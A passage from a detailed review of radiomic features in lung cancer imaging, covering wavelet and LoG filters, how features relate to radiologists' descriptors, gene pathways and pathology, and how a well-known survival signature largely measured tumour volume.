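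The software does this along each of the three axes, with either L or H each time, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 copies of the scan, from LLL to HHH. LLL is blurred in every direction. HLL keeps fast changes along one axis and blurs along the other two. HHH keeps only what changes quickly along all three, which in a CT scan of soft tissue is largely noise.

The eight wavelet copies together hold the same information as the scan, because the transform is reversible. Wavelets can therefore make a pattern easier for a formula to pick up, but they do not add new patterns. *Development and validation of a nomogram using interpretable machine learning*, a study of lung lesions, nevertheless justifies wavelets as a way to capture fine heterogeneity that "cannot be identified in the original image domain". The LLL copy has less fine detail than the original.

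The Laplacian of Gaussian (LoG) filter picks out blobs of a chosen size. It blurs the scan over a distance called sigma, then measures how much brighter or darker each point is than its surroundings. According to the PyRadiomics documentation, a low sigma emphasises fine texture and a high sigma emphasises coarse texture. In three dimensions, the filter responds most strongly to a ball about 3.5 times sigma across, so a sigma of 1 mm suits specks of about 3.5 mm and a sigma of 3 mm suits blobs of about 10 mm.

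That makes LoG features easier to picture than wavelet features, but they can still be misread in two ways. If the nodule is 10 mm across, the largest response at a sigma of 3 mm comes from the contrast between the nodule and the lung, not from anything inside the nodule. The sign is also the reverse of what a reader would expect. The Laplacian is negative at the centre of a bright blob, so a calcified speck has a low value in the filtered image and a small hollow has a high one.

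### From 107 features to 1,316

Each filtered copy adds another 93 first-order and texture features to the original 107.

| Images used | Calculation | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original scan | 14 + 93 | 107 |
| Plus 8 wavelet copies | 8 × 93 = 744 | 851 |
| Plus 5 LoG copies | 5 × 93 = 465 | 1,316 |

Researchers often extract even more features. *Radiomic model with SHAP-based interpretability for predicting invasiveness of pure ground-glass nodules* starts from 1,834. Totals can also mislead. *Prediction of EGFR mutations in non-small cell lung cancer* and *Associations between Statin/Omega3 Usage and MRI-Based Radiomics Signatures in Prostate Cancer* both report 944 features per image, but the lung study added a local binary pattern filter to the wavelets and the prostate study added an LoG filter, so only 851 features are defined the same way in both. The nomogram study attributes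 its 744 wavelet features to six filtered copies of the image, but that number requires eight. It also classes all 744 as textural, although 144 are first-order.

Many of the extra features nearly duplicate others. The EGFR study extracted 944 features each from CT and PET, and removing those with a correlation of 0.9 or more left 441 of the 1,888. The European Society of Radiology's *The effect of preprocessing filters on predictive performance in radiomics* warns that filters add irrelevant and redundant features and create a high risk of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

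Yang, Hui and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of single pulmonary nodule growth by CT radiomics and clinical features*, computed 1,316 features for 228 lung nodules and trained models on 70% of the nodules to predict which would grow within a year. A LASSO reduced the features to ten, six of which came from the run, zone and dependence matrices. Three of the more flexible models reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training nodules, and 0.71, 0.77 and 0.81 on the rest. A logistic regression on the ten features and the patient's age did best, at 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.95). Classifying nodules by average length alone, with a cutoff of 6.3 mm, gave 0.78.

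### Reading a long feature name

PyRadiomics builds a feature's name from its steps. An example is wavelet-LLH_glszm_SmallAreaHighGrayLevelEmphasis.

| Part of the name | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| wavelet | passes the scan through a wavelet filter |
| LLH | blurs along two axes and keeps fast changes along the third |
| glszm | sorts the copy into grey levels and finds the connected zones |
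| SmallArea | divides by the square of each zone's size |
| HighGrayLevel | multiplies by the square of each zone's level |
| Emphasis | averages over all the zones |

The formula is Σ [P(i,j) × i² / j²] / N_z. The nearest plain description is "many tiny spots where the brightness rises steeply along the third axis". *Image filtering*, the manual for another radiomics program, Pictologics, orders the axes x, y, z, so the third would run from slice to slice. A reader has to check that the program used here follows the same order.

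Even with that settled, the value does not identify a pattern, because different combinations of size and level can contribute the same amount, as with long run high grey level emphasis. The grey levels also depend on the tumour's orientation. With a Haar wavelet, steep falls in brightness are negative and steep rises positive, so the falls get level 1 and the rises get the top levels. Turning the tumour upside down would swap them and change the feature, although the tissue would be the same.

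### "Second-order" and "higher-order"

Papers often sort features by order but disagree on what "order" means. In statistics, and in Julesz's vision experiments, first-order refers to single points and second-order to pairs of points. By that definition, only the GLCM is second-order. Runs, zones and neighbourhoods can involve many voxels, so they are higher-order.

Many radiomics papers call all five matrices second-order. *Generalization optimizing machine learning to improve CT scan radiomics*, a study of immunotherapy for lung cancer, counts all 75 texture features as second-order. In *The impact of Inter-observation variation on radiomic features of pulmonary nodules*, "second" refers to the second step of a calculation, not to pairs of voxels. The software first builds a matrix from the image, then computes the features from the matrix.

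"Higher-order" is used just as loosely. Some writers apply it to features based on runs, zones and neighbourhoods, and others to any feature computed on a filtered image. By the second definition, the mean of the LLL wavelet image is a higher-order feature, although it is essentially the tumour's average density after some blurring, multiplied by a constant. A feature's order is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to interpret, and the names of its matrix and filter are more useful.

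### What a clinician could say about a high value

The table lists one or two of the clearest features from each family. The right-hand column gives what a clinician would still have to find out from the scan or the settings.

| Family and feature | What a high value suggests | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLRLM: short run emphasis | fine mottling | whether the mottling is tissue or scanner noise |
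| GLSZM: large area emphasis | large connected zones of one grey level | whether the zones are solid blocks or threads joined at the corners, and how far the tumour's size raises the value |
| GLDM: large dependence emphasis | smooth tissue | whether the tissue is smooth or the scan was blurred |
| NGTDM: coarseness | brightness that changes slowly from place to place | whether the tumour is simply small |
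| NGTDM: busyness | rapid changes between neighbours | how the software numbered the grey levels |
| LLL wavelet copy: any feature | the same as the unfiltered feature, on a blurred scan | the same as for the unfiltered feature |
| Other wavelet copies: texture features | no pattern with a familiar name | which axis the letters refer to, and what a "high" level means |
| LoG copy: 90th percentile | areas darker than their surroundings, at a scale set by sigma | whether the response comes from inside the nodule or from its edge |

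A clinician could usually describe a feature from the unfiltered families as "smooth" or "fine-grained" and check that against the image. These words are fairly crude for 51 features, and several features would share the same word. The joint features, which combine a grey level with a run length, zone size or dependence count, are harder to put into words. To check a feature computed on a high-pass wavelet copy, the clinician would need to see the filtered image, which radiologists do not normally read.

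## How features compare with radiologists' descriptions and tumour biology

So far, the judgements about which features a person can picture have been based on formulas and imaginary tumours. Studies of real tumours offer two outside checks. Comparing feature values with radiologists' descriptions of the same tumours tests premise 2, that a clinician can say what in the image makes a value high. Comparing the values with tissue and gene activity tests premise 3, that the property means something clinically or biologically.

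### Nine descriptors and 57 features

The most direct comparison with radiologists is *Associations between radiologist-defined semantic and automatically computed radiomic features* (Yip, Liu and colleagues, 2017). Three thoracic radiologists independently scored the CT scans of 258 lung adenocarcinomas for nine descriptors. The study used the majority score, and the radiologists reviewed the scan together when all three scores differed. Software computed nearly 300 features for each tumour. After the team dropped features that largely duplicated others, 57 remained, 47 of them computed from wavelet- or LoG-filtered copies of the scans.

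Three of the descriptors are recorded as present or absent: cavitation (a gas-filled hole in the tumour), air bronchogram (an air-filled airway visible inside it) and calcification. For these, the AUC measures how well a feature separates tumours with the sign from those without it. The other six are rated on scales of three or four steps, so the team used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. The table gives the size of each correlation without its plus or minus sign.

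| Descriptor | Most closely related feature | Strength | Median across features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cavitation | GLCM cluster prominence | AUC 0.76 | |
| Calcification | kurtosis | AUC 0.68 | |
| Air bronchogram | a GLCM feature on a wavelet copy | AUC 0.66 | |
| Density (ground-glass, part-solid, solid) | median intensity | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Contour (round to irregular) | sphericity | 0.57 | 0.28 |
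| Border definition | sphericity | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Lobulation | tumour volume | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Spiculation | minimum of a wavelet copy | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Concavity (notches in the edge) | sphericity | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The two strongest correlations are expected from the features' formulas. Solid tumours have a higher median intensity, and irregular tumours have a lower sphericity. Kurtosis is linked to calcification, and cluster prominence to cavitation, which also makes sense because a few voxels with intensities far from the average raise both features.

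Clinicians, however, need to infer a tumour's appearance from the feature value. Kurtosis is much less useful for this, and a radiologist can look for calcification directly. Calcification was present in 11% of the tumours. If the kurtosis values of calcified and uncalcified tumours formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 would mean that a value above the midpoint between them raises the chance of calcification from 11% to about 18%.

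Spiculation matters most for Lung-RADS because it can move a nodule into category 4X. No feature had a correlation with spiculation above 0.25. Sphericity falls as spiculation increases, but the correlation is weaker than one might expect from the formula for sphericity.

### Finer than the eye, or measuring something else

Yip and colleagues suggest that the features capture differences that radiologists miss. Radiologists sort tumours into a few categories, so a tiny cavity and a large one both count as "yes", whereas a feature can take any value. The weak correlations would then reflect extra information in the features. Alternatively, the features may respond mostly to something other than the descriptor, such as the tumour's size, noise in the scan or how someone drew the outline.

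The coarse scales can explain only a little of why the correlations are weak. A feature that ranked all 258 tumours perfectly by spiculation would still have a correlation of 0.93 with the study's three spiculation categories. For contour, where 64% of the tumours fell into one category, the highest possible correlation would be 0.85.

Disagreement between radiologists further limits how closely a feature can match their descriptions. Bashir, Kawa and colleagues (2019), in *Non-invasive classification of non-small cell lung cancer*, measured how well two thoracic radiologists agreed on the scans of 106 patients, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for cavitation and 0.74 for a ground-glass component, but only 0.27 for spiculation and 0.20 for the type of margin. If the readers in the study by Yip and colleagues were no more consistent about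 spiculation, a feature that measured it perfectly would have a correlation of roughly 0.7 with their majority score, whereas the best feature in that study reached 0.25.

The two teams also seem to have used "cavitation" differently. Yip and colleagues recorded it in 59% of their adenocarcinomas, and Bashir and colleagues in one of 64. Bashir and colleagues recorded small bubble-like areas separately, but including those would raise their share to only about 22%. A feature that matched one team's definition of cavitation could therefore not match the other's.

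For spiculation, the second explanation, that standard features mostly measure something else, is more convincing. *Reproducible and Interpretable Spiculation Quantification for Lung Cancer Screening* supports this, because its purpose-built measure of spikes on the nodule's surface reached a correlation of 0.48 with a radiologist's spiculation score, which suggests that a formula designed for this descriptor can follow it much better than standard features do. For contour, the first explanation is more plausible. Sphericity reached 0.57 out of a possible 0.85, and it followed the spikiness of Limkin and colleagues' 3D-printed tumours almost perfectly.

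Another lung study found a much closer link between sphericity and spiculation. Lee, Do and colleagues (2022), in *A Radiomics Approach on Chest CT Distinguishes Primary Lung Cancer*, examined 239 people with colorectal cancer and a single lung nodule, which was either a new lung cancer or a metastasis from the bowel. The correlation between sphericity and a spiculated margin was −0.6. Part of this correlation comes from combining the two diseases. The lung cancers were more often spiculated than the metastases (47% against 6%) and less spherical (average sphericity 0.63 against 0.73). These differences would produce a correlation of about −0.3 across the whole group even if sphericity and spiculation were unrelated within each disease.

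Lee and colleagues' model used sphericity and three texture features. In 40 patients from two other hospitals, it identified 10 of 12 lung cancers and all 28 metastases. Two radiologists identified 11 and 10 of the cancers, and each identified 26 of the metastases. In an earlier test group, both the model and the radiologists missed nearly half of the lung cancers. These similarities would be expected if the features mostly picked up the signs that radiologists already use.

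### Which predicts better in new patients

If radiomic features contain information that radiologists miss, adding them to radiologists' descriptors should improve outcome prediction. The evidence on this is mixed.

Bashir and colleagues tried to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, the other common type of non-small-cell lung cancer. They used data from 106 patients to train three models, one on 11 descriptors, one on 115 radiomic features and one on both. They tested all three on 100 patients from a public archive, whose scans a different radiologist had scored.

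| Model | AUC, training patients | AUC, new patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptors | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Radiomic features | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.56 |

The radiomic model had more features than patients, so it could fit the training group perfectly by chance. It was a random forest, a large set of decision trees each trained on only part of the data, so the team could test each tree on the patients left out of its training. In this check, done before the test on new patients, the radiomic model was wrong in 36 to 41% of cases, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Always answering "adenocarcinoma" would have been wrong in 40%. The model based on the descriptors worked, but adding the radiomic features made it fail.

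The most useful descriptors were air bronchogram, ground-glass component and cavitation, while spiculation and margins contributed nothing. Air bronchogram was useful even though the two readers agreed on it only moderately (kappa 0.34).

*Quantifying lung cancer heterogeneity using novel CT features* (2022) reports the opposite result for survival. The researchers combined eight features they had chosen in an earlier study into a single score. In 61 patients from another hospital, the score predicted five-year survival with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.61 for a model built on diameter and five descriptors. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because diameter alone reached 0.68 in the same patients. With so few patients, the remaining gap of 0.08 could easily be due to chance, but the score separated patients with better and worse survival in both hospitals' data.

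The same researchers checked each of the eight features against the five descriptors in up to four groups of patients. Six of the 40 possible links were statistically significant in the same direction in at least two groups. Four of those six concerned whether the tumour touched the lining of the lung, which describes its location. One link reversed between groups, with long run high grey level emphasis higher in spiculated tumours in the original group and lower in another. A clinician who had learned the first association would have misread the second group's scans.

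### A dictionary for Lung-RADS

In a December 2025 preprint, Fathi Jouzdani and colleagues present a dictionary that matches ten Lung-RADS descriptors with radiomic features that could stand in for them. They took the matches from the literature, and eight expert reviewers approved them.

As a demonstration, Fathi Jouzdani and colleagues computed 110 PyRadiomics features for the nodules of 977 patients from 12 public collections. They had labels for 499 patients and used a method that also learns from the other 478. They compared seven ways of selecting features and ten kinds of classifier, and the best combination reached a mean validation accuracy of 0.79. Features that correspond to density, margin irregularity and spiculation ranked high by SHAP value, which they take as support for the dictionary.

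The classifier's accuracy of 0.79 is not evidence that the dictionary's descriptors are correct, because the classifier uses only the feature values. Its accuracy would be the same if every descriptor were wrong.

The SHAP ranking has a similar problem. It can show which features the classifier relied on, but the dictionary supplies the words for them. If the dictionary wrongly matched a feature to spiculation, the classifier would seem to rely on spiculation. Almost any match would look sensible, because most Lung-RADS descriptors have some connection with cancer.

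The approval of eight experts is better evidence, because they can reject a match that contradicts a feature's definition or their clinical experience. But a definition alone does not show how a feature behaves in tumours of different sizes and textures. The breast cancer dictionary by Gorji and colleagues, from the same research group, shows what reviewers can miss. Eight people also reviewed its 56 literature-based entries: three medical physicists, three doctors, a radiologist and a biologist. Its descriptors come from BI-RADS, the breast counterpart of Lung-RADS, but the formulas are the same as for lung tumours, so the earlier examples apply to it too.

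| Feature | Dictionary's meaning of a high value | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface-to-volume ratio | "More complex or irregular surface" | A smooth 10 mm nodule (0.60 per mm) scores higher than an irregular 20 mm tumour (0.50) |
| Kurtosis | "Intensities cluster tightly around the mean", a sign of homogeneity | A solid nodule with 2% calcium scores 32, and the same nodule without calcium scores 3 |
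| Informational measure of correlation 1 | "Texture patterns are more complex overall" | Patch A, with its three blocks, scores higher than the scattered Patch B |
| Cluster tendency and cluster prominence | Homogeneity for tendency, heterogeneity for prominence | Both measure how far pairs are from the average pair, so a tumour with a very high tendency must also have a very high prominence |
| Uniformity and GLDM grey-level non-uniformity | Homogeneity for uniformity, heterogeneity for non-uniformity | Non-uniformity is uniformity multiplied by the number of voxels |

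The example in the section on shape features contradicts the surface-to-volume entry. A lung dictionary that matched this ratio to an irregular margin would have the same fault, and neither the reviewers' approval nor the classifier's accuracy would reveal it.

The last row matters for the breast study, whose classifier distinguished triple-negative cancers from other breast cancers. High GLDM non-uniformity pushed its predictions towards triple-negative. According to the dictionary, this meant heterogeneous tissue, which contradicted the literature. Gorji and colleagues attributed the contradiction to the classifier's imperfect accuracy and the lack of consensus in earlier studies. A simpler explanation is that the dictionary entry is wrong, since the feature rises when a tumour is larger or more uniform.

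Researchers can also give the same feature opposite meanings. Gorji and colleagues list GLCM correlation under homogeneity, whereas Lee and colleagues interpret it as a sign of heterogeneity. Both interpretations are defensible. The feature is high in a part-solid nodule, where most voxels resemble their neighbours but the nodule as a whole contains two very different kinds of tissue. A clinician could not infer this combination from either label alone.

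Gorji and colleagues inferred the meanings of 52 other features from the classifier's behaviour, which proved unreliable. The dictionary links a large maximum diameter to an irregular shape and spiculated margin, but a large major axis length to a round or oval shape and smooth margin, although both mainly measure how long the tumour is. The classifier was also a weak basis for a dictionary, with an accuracy of 0.83 in validation but only 0.67 to 0.69 on 317 patients from two other collections. Always answering "not triple-negative" would have been right for 72% of those patients, because 227 of them did not have triple-negative cancer.

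A more informative test would have radiologists rank real nodules by the property that the dictionary assigns to a feature, without seeing the feature's values. If their ranking matched the feature's, the dictionary entry would be sound. Amadasun and King ran a similar test with photographs of textures, and Limkin and colleagues ran one with plastic tumours.

A generated description can also match the computed terms and still be wrong. *Reading the Mask* (2026) describes a system that converts PyRadiomics shape measurements of breast tumours into BI-RADS terms, from which a language model writes a rationale. The text matched the computed terms in 21,080 of 21,084 places, a "faithfulness" of 99.98%. But the system classified 1,313 of 1,506 findings as masses when it used experts' outlines and 1,150 when it used automatic ones. At least 163 findings therefore received two different classifications,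 and a rationale that repeated either one would count as faithful.

Other researchers start from radiologists' descriptions, so nobody has to work out afterwards what a formula measures. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* describes a model that learns from radiologists' assessments of nodules, including 1,261 from a large American screening trial. A drawback is that the radiologists' disagreements carry over into the model.

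### Gene activity

A feature without a good visual description could still have a biological meaning. Grossmann, Stringfield and colleagues (2017), in *Defining the biological basis of radiomic phenotypes in lung cancer*, looked for one in tumour gene activity. They used CT scans and gene measurements from 262 patients in the United States and checked the results in 89 patients in the Netherlands.

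They computed 636 features per tumour and, for each feature, ranked about 21,800 genes by how closely their activity followed the feature's value across patients. They then compared each ranking with 511 pathways, which are groups of genes that work together on a task such as cell division. If a pathway's genes gathered at the top or bottom of the ranking, they counted the feature as associated with that pathway. This gave about 325,000 possible associations. A clustering method sorted them into modules, sets of features associated with the same sets of pathways, and 13 of 20 candidate modules were confirmed in the Dutch patients.

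For each module, the team also took the single feature that best predicted whether a pathway was active in the American patients and tested it on the Dutch patients. The AUCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.72.

| Feature | Pathway | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of an LoG copy | energy production from sugar | 0.72 |
| GLCM informational correlation | movement of AMPA receptors, which nerve cells use to receive signals | 0.69 |
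| Sphericity and compactness | activation of NF-κB, a protein that drives inflammation | 0.66 |
| GLCM correlation on the HHH wavelet copy | cholesterol production | 0.64 |
| Entropy of an LoG copy | transcription by RNA polymerase III | 0.62 |

Some of these pairings are hard to explain. In soft tissue, the HHH copy of the image is largely noise, yet a feature from it predicted cholesterol production. The nerve-cell pathway was the best-predicted one in three of the 13 modules, each time from a different feature. Genes often have several functions, so the association may be real without involving nerves, but then the pathway's name is misleading. Grossmann and colleagues acknowledge that the neural and circadian-clock pathways in two small modules have no obvious role in lung cancer, based on existing research.

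They also tested two predictions in tissue. A radiomic feature from the modules associated with survival had predicted a strong or weak immune response in 22 tumours. The team stained these tumours for CD3, a marker of T cells, and found higher feature values in the tumours with more staining (p = 0.008). They also stained 24 tumours for RelA, a part of NF-κB, to test whether sphericity predicted inflammation, and the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Both tests were one-sided, which halves the p-value when the result goes in the expected direction. The tumours had relatively high or low predictions, so a difference was easier to find than it would be in typical patients. The CD3 result is still the most concrete biological evidence in the paper, because a pathologist can see T cells under a microscope.

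In the Dutch patients, a survival model using stage and tumour type had a c-index of 0.65, and adding a published radiomic signature did not significantly improve it (p = 0.3). Adding both the signature and a set of gene measurements raised the c-index to 0.73, significantly better than the clinical and gene data without radiomics (p = 0.01). The signature seems to contain some extra information, but it improved predictions significantly only when combined with gene measurements, which require the tissue sample that radiomics might otherwise replace.

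### Tissue under the microscope

Cells and tissue structure are closer than gene activity to what a scanner records, so links between them and radiomic features should be easier to interpret. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of lymph node metastasis in lung adenocarcinoma*, looked for such links in 90 patients who had a PET/CT scan, which combines CT with a map of how much radioactive glucose each part of the body takes up. Two features remained after selection, one from CT and one from PET. The researchers compared these with eight software measurements of the cells in the 25 patients who had digitised tissue slides.

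Some of the pairs correlated at p < 0.05, but a few will do so by chance when many pairs are tested. After correction for this, none of the correlations was significant. The study was too small to rule out moderate links, because with 25 patients and 16 pairs, a correlation had to reach about 0.57 to stay significant after correction.

Even a strong correlation would have explained little, because several of the eight measurements are as difficult to interpret as wavelet features. One is the average horizontal position of the cells' cytoplasm within the image tile, and it is hard to see what that could reveal about a tumour.

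Li and colleagues found significant correlations with Ki-67, a protein that marks dividing cells, in 75 patients. The correlation was 0.61 for long run high grey level emphasis on PET and 0.33 for energy on CT. The PET link is plausible, since fast-growing tumours tend to take up more glucose and this feature increases with the square of the grey level. Average uptake might therefore correlate with Ki-67 just as strongly, and clinicians would understand it more easily. The CT link is harder to interpret, because energy could reflect tumour size, density or both.

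The survival study, *Quantifying lung cancer heterogeneity using novel CT features*, compared its eight features with tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. The four strongest correlations had magnitudes of 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.23 for diameter. A correlation of 0.33 means the feature accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ranking by grade. The researchers also tested the features against three gene mutations. Four of the 24 comparisons had p < 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. One of the four was based on only two patients with the mutation.

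### What a pathway correlation tells a clinician

The best AUC that Grossmann and colleagues found for a feature predicting an active pathway was 0.72. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, if the pathway is active in half of all tumours, a high value on such a feature would raise the probability that a patient's tumour has the active pathway from 50% to about 66%. About a third of patients with a high value would therefore not have it.

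Intensity variance belongs to modules associated with the immune system, the cell cycle and the body's response to insulin, so a high value has many possible biological explanations. Several other features also belong to the immune modules.

A correlation between a feature and a pathway also does not show that the pathway causes the pattern on the scan. Ten of the 13 modules were associated with cancer stage and five with the type of lung cancer. A feature could predict a pathway because advanced tumours, or squamous ones, differ from others in both the feature and the pathway. The feature would then indicate the stage or type, which the medical record often already contains.

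The descriptors that radiologists use have a physical explanation that pathway correlations lack. In a ground-glass area, for example, the air left among the tumour cells lowers the Hounsfield value. A clinician can relate the number to the cells, and can notice when that relationship fails, such as when a breathing artefact blurs the image. Nobody has described a similar physical link between cholesterol production and a correlation in the HHH copy. If there is one, it must involve something that changes how tissue absorbs X-rays, such as dead cells, scar tissue or air.

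Fournier, Costaridou and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction between radiomics and conventional imaging measurements, such as tissue density or blood flow, in *Incorporating radiomics into clinical trials*, a consensus statement endorsed by the European Society of Radiology. They describe the conventional measurements as "directly linked to biological process", but write that for radiomics "indirect associations" are "assumed". Researchers choose a conventional measurement because they know what it reflects, whereas they select radiomic features that predict an outcome and look for a biological explanation afterwards, if at all.

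Fournier and colleagues consider a biological explanation optional, even for a signature used in a clinical trial. This makes sense if the aim is prediction, since a score can rank patients correctly without anyone knowing why. But it leaves premise 3 unsupported, because a clinician who is given the feature as an explanation needs to know how it relates to the biology.

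## When a texture feature measures tumour volume

Premise 4 is that a feature's value comes from the property its name describes, and not from the tumour's size, the scanner or the outline. Size is the easiest of these to test because the software reports the tumour's volume along with the other features. The best-known radiomic signature for lung cancer turned out to depend heavily on volume.

### Four features out of 440

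Hugo Aerts and colleagues published the signature in 2014. *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics* (Putz and Fietkau, 2021), a commentary by two radiation oncologists in Erlangen, describes its development. Aerts's team computed 440 features from CT scans and sorted them into four groups: intensity, shape, texture and wavelet. From each group they kept the one feature that best combined stability with the ability to predict survival.

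| Group | Feature kept |
| --- | --- |
| Intensity | energy |
| Shape | compactness |
| Texture | grey-level non-uniformity, from the run length matrix |
| Wavelet | the same non-uniformity feature, computed on the HLH copy |

They fitted a Cox regression on these four features to 422 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer. The model predicted survival in another group of lung cancer patients and in two groups with head and neck cancer, with c-indices of 0.65 to 0.69. Three later studies tested it on further patients. In one of them, the gene-activity study by Grossmann and colleagues, it did not significantly improve on stage and tumour type alone. By 2021 more than a thousand papers had cited the original paper.

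Few radiomic models work in other hospitals, let alone in another cancer, so these results looked very promising. The 2014 paper described the signature as capturing heterogeneity within the tumour. The feature names make that interpretation seem plausible, since a tumour made of varied tissue should have non-uniform grey levels.

### Energy

Energy is the sum of the squared intensities, and a little algebra separates the tumour's size from its appearance:

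energy = N × (mean² + variance)

The energy of Patch A is 16 × (826.6 + 429.7) = 20,100. Two copies of Patch A have the same mean and variance but twice the voxels, so their energy is 40,200.

The shift of 2,000 that PyRadiomics suggests for CT makes energy depend more on size. For Patch A, the bracket becomes about 4,116,000, and the variance makes up only 0.01% of it. With this shift, changing a nodule from ground-glass to solid multiplies its energy by 1.7, whereas growth from 6 mm to 15 mm multiplies it by 15.6. The documentation warns that energy is "volume-confounded" and that a larger shift makes this worse. It gives the same warning for root mean square, which doesn't grow with the tumour because it divides by N. It doesn't give the warning for the run-length and size-zone non-uniformity features, even though they do grow with the tumour.

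### Grey-level non-uniformity

To compute grey-level non-uniformity, the software counts the runs at each grey level, squares the counts, adds them up and divides by the total number of runs. If N_r is the number of runs and r_i is the share of them at level i, this is the same as:

grey-level non-uniformity = N_r × Σ r_i²

The normalised version is the sum of squared shares, without N_r. Here are the horizontal runs of the two patches, and of several copies of Patch A placed apart so that no runs join.

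| Image | Runs at levels 1, 2, 3 | N_r | Non-uniformity | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch A | 4, 2, 2 | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Two copies of Patch A | 8, 4, 4 | 16 | 6 | 0.375 |
| Ten copies of Patch A | 40, 20, 20 | 80 | 30 | 0.375 |
| Patch B | 8, 4, 4 | 16 | 6 | 0.375 |

Ten copies contain the same pattern as one, but their value is ten times as high. Arrangement also affects the value, which is twice as high for Patch B as for Patch A, but in a real tumour it can have far less effect than volume. The number of runs, N_r, can't exceed the number of voxels, and in the benchmark lung cancer of Zwanenburg and colleagues there are 55 to 70% as many runs as voxels. Breaking up every run in that tumour would multiply N_r by 1.8 at most, whereas lung tumours differ in volume by factors of hundreds.

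The name is also misleading when tumours are the same size, because a more uniform tumour has a higher "non-uniformity". The next table gives approximate values for three imaginary nodules with 25 HU of noise, 25 HU bins and 1 mm voxels.

| Nodule | Voxels | Non-uniformity | Normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-solid, 15 mm | 1,767 | 240 | 0.17 |
| Evenly solid, 15 mm | 1,767 | 340 | 0.25 |
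| Evenly solid, 30 mm | 14,137 | 2,600 | 0.25 |

The part-solid nodule, the only one of the three with two kinds of tissue, has the lowest value. The large, uniform nodule has a value about eleven times as high.

The wavelet feature in the signature also depends on tumour volume. Filtering changes the intensities inside the outline but not the number of voxels, so the number of runs still grows with the tumour. Compactness doesn't depend on volume, because both PyRadiomics versions of it are calculated only from sphericity, which is unaffected by size.

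Among the default PyRadiomics features, energy, total energy and six non-uniformity features (two each from the run, zone and dependence matrices) grow roughly in proportion to the number of voxels when the texture stays the same. With the common set of filters that yields 1,316 features, PyRadiomics computes these eight on 14 versions of the scan, so they account for 112 of the 1,316 features.

### Welch's shuffled scans

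Welch, McIntosh and colleagues, including Aerts, tested what the signature was measuring (*Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, 2019). They used PyRadiomics to refit the four-feature model on the original 422 lung patients, then tested it on 527 patients with head and neck cancer.

They then randomly shuffled the voxels of the scans but kept the original tumour outlines. A model that depended on texture should do much worse on these scans. They also measured how well tumour volume alone predicted survival.

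| What the model used | c-index |
| --- | --- |
| Four features, real scans, head and neck | 0.64 |
| Four features, shuffled scans, head and neck | 0.64 |
| Four features, shuffled scans, lung | 0.60 |
| Tumour volume alone | 0.64 |

In the head and neck patients, the model did as well on noise as on tumours. Putz and Fietkau report no significant difference between the signature and volume alone (p = 0.90).

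Three of the four features correlated strongly with tumour volume. The rank correlation for grey-level non-uniformity was 0.97 in one dataset and 0.99 in the other, and for its wavelet version it was 0.99 in both. The correlations for these two features and energy ranged from 0.76 to 0.99, so the 0.76 must belong to energy. Air probably weakens energy's correlation with volume. Energy sums the squared voxel values, so unless those values are shifted first, one voxel of lung at −500 HU adds as much as about 156 voxels of soft tissue at 40 HU. The fourth feature, compactness, had a correlation of only −0.38.

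Shuffling changes each tumour's non-uniformity somewhat, but a tumour with a hundred times the volume of another still has a far higher value, so the ranking of patients and the c-index hardly change. When Welch's team adjusted the features for volume, the features correlated less with volume and predicted survival less well. The team concluded that the signature was a surrogate for tumour volume and that its intensity and texture values did not matter for prognosis.

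### How the selection favoured size

The 2014 study unintentionally selected three features that measure tumour volume. Welch and colleagues suspect the cause was its selection procedure, which looked for stable, prognostic features.

Stability tests compare how much a feature changes when someone repeats the scan or redraws the outline with how much it varies between patients. A 10% change from redrawing the outline would be negligible for volume, which differs about 200-fold between a 15 mm nodule and the benchmark tumour, whose volume equals that of a sphere 88 mm across. The same 10% change could reorder many patients on a purely textural feature that varies by only 30% between them. Features that grow with size therefore look stable, and most of the others look noisy.

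Patients with larger lung cancers also tend to die sooner, so the size-dependent features passed the prognostic test as well. Three of the four chosen features carried mostly the same information. Choosing the best feature from each group was presumably meant to capture four different kinds of information, but the groups are defined by how the software computes a feature. Vallières and colleagues had reported in 2017, two years before Welch's paper, that the signature's features correlated strongly with volume.

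Filtering out correlated features, as Sugai and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem by itself. A filter like theirs would have removed the duplicate non-uniformity feature from Aerts's signature, but the remaining one would still have measured volume under a texture name.

### What the signature's defenders can say

Aerts and colleagues had compared their signature with volume. Adding the signature to volume gave a statistically significant improvement in all three of their external datasets.

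| External dataset | Volume alone | Volume plus signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Putz and Fietkau call these gains moderate. The signature correctly ordered one to three more pairs of patients out of every 100 that the c-index compares.

The replication was also inexact. Welch and colleagues took their head and neck patients from a different study and used PyRadiomics, whereas Aerts's team had used its own Matlab code, so the feature values will have differed. The signature's true accuracy may therefore not be 0.64. But these differences do little to support interpreting the features as texture, because any program that adds up squared intensities, or multiplies by the number of runs, will produce values that grow with the tumour.

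Compactness is the best part of the defence. It predicted survival independently of volume when Welch's team put both into a Cox model, and it might account for some of the small gains in the original paper. But compactness describes a tumour's outline, so this supports radiologists' existing belief that a tumour's shape matters.

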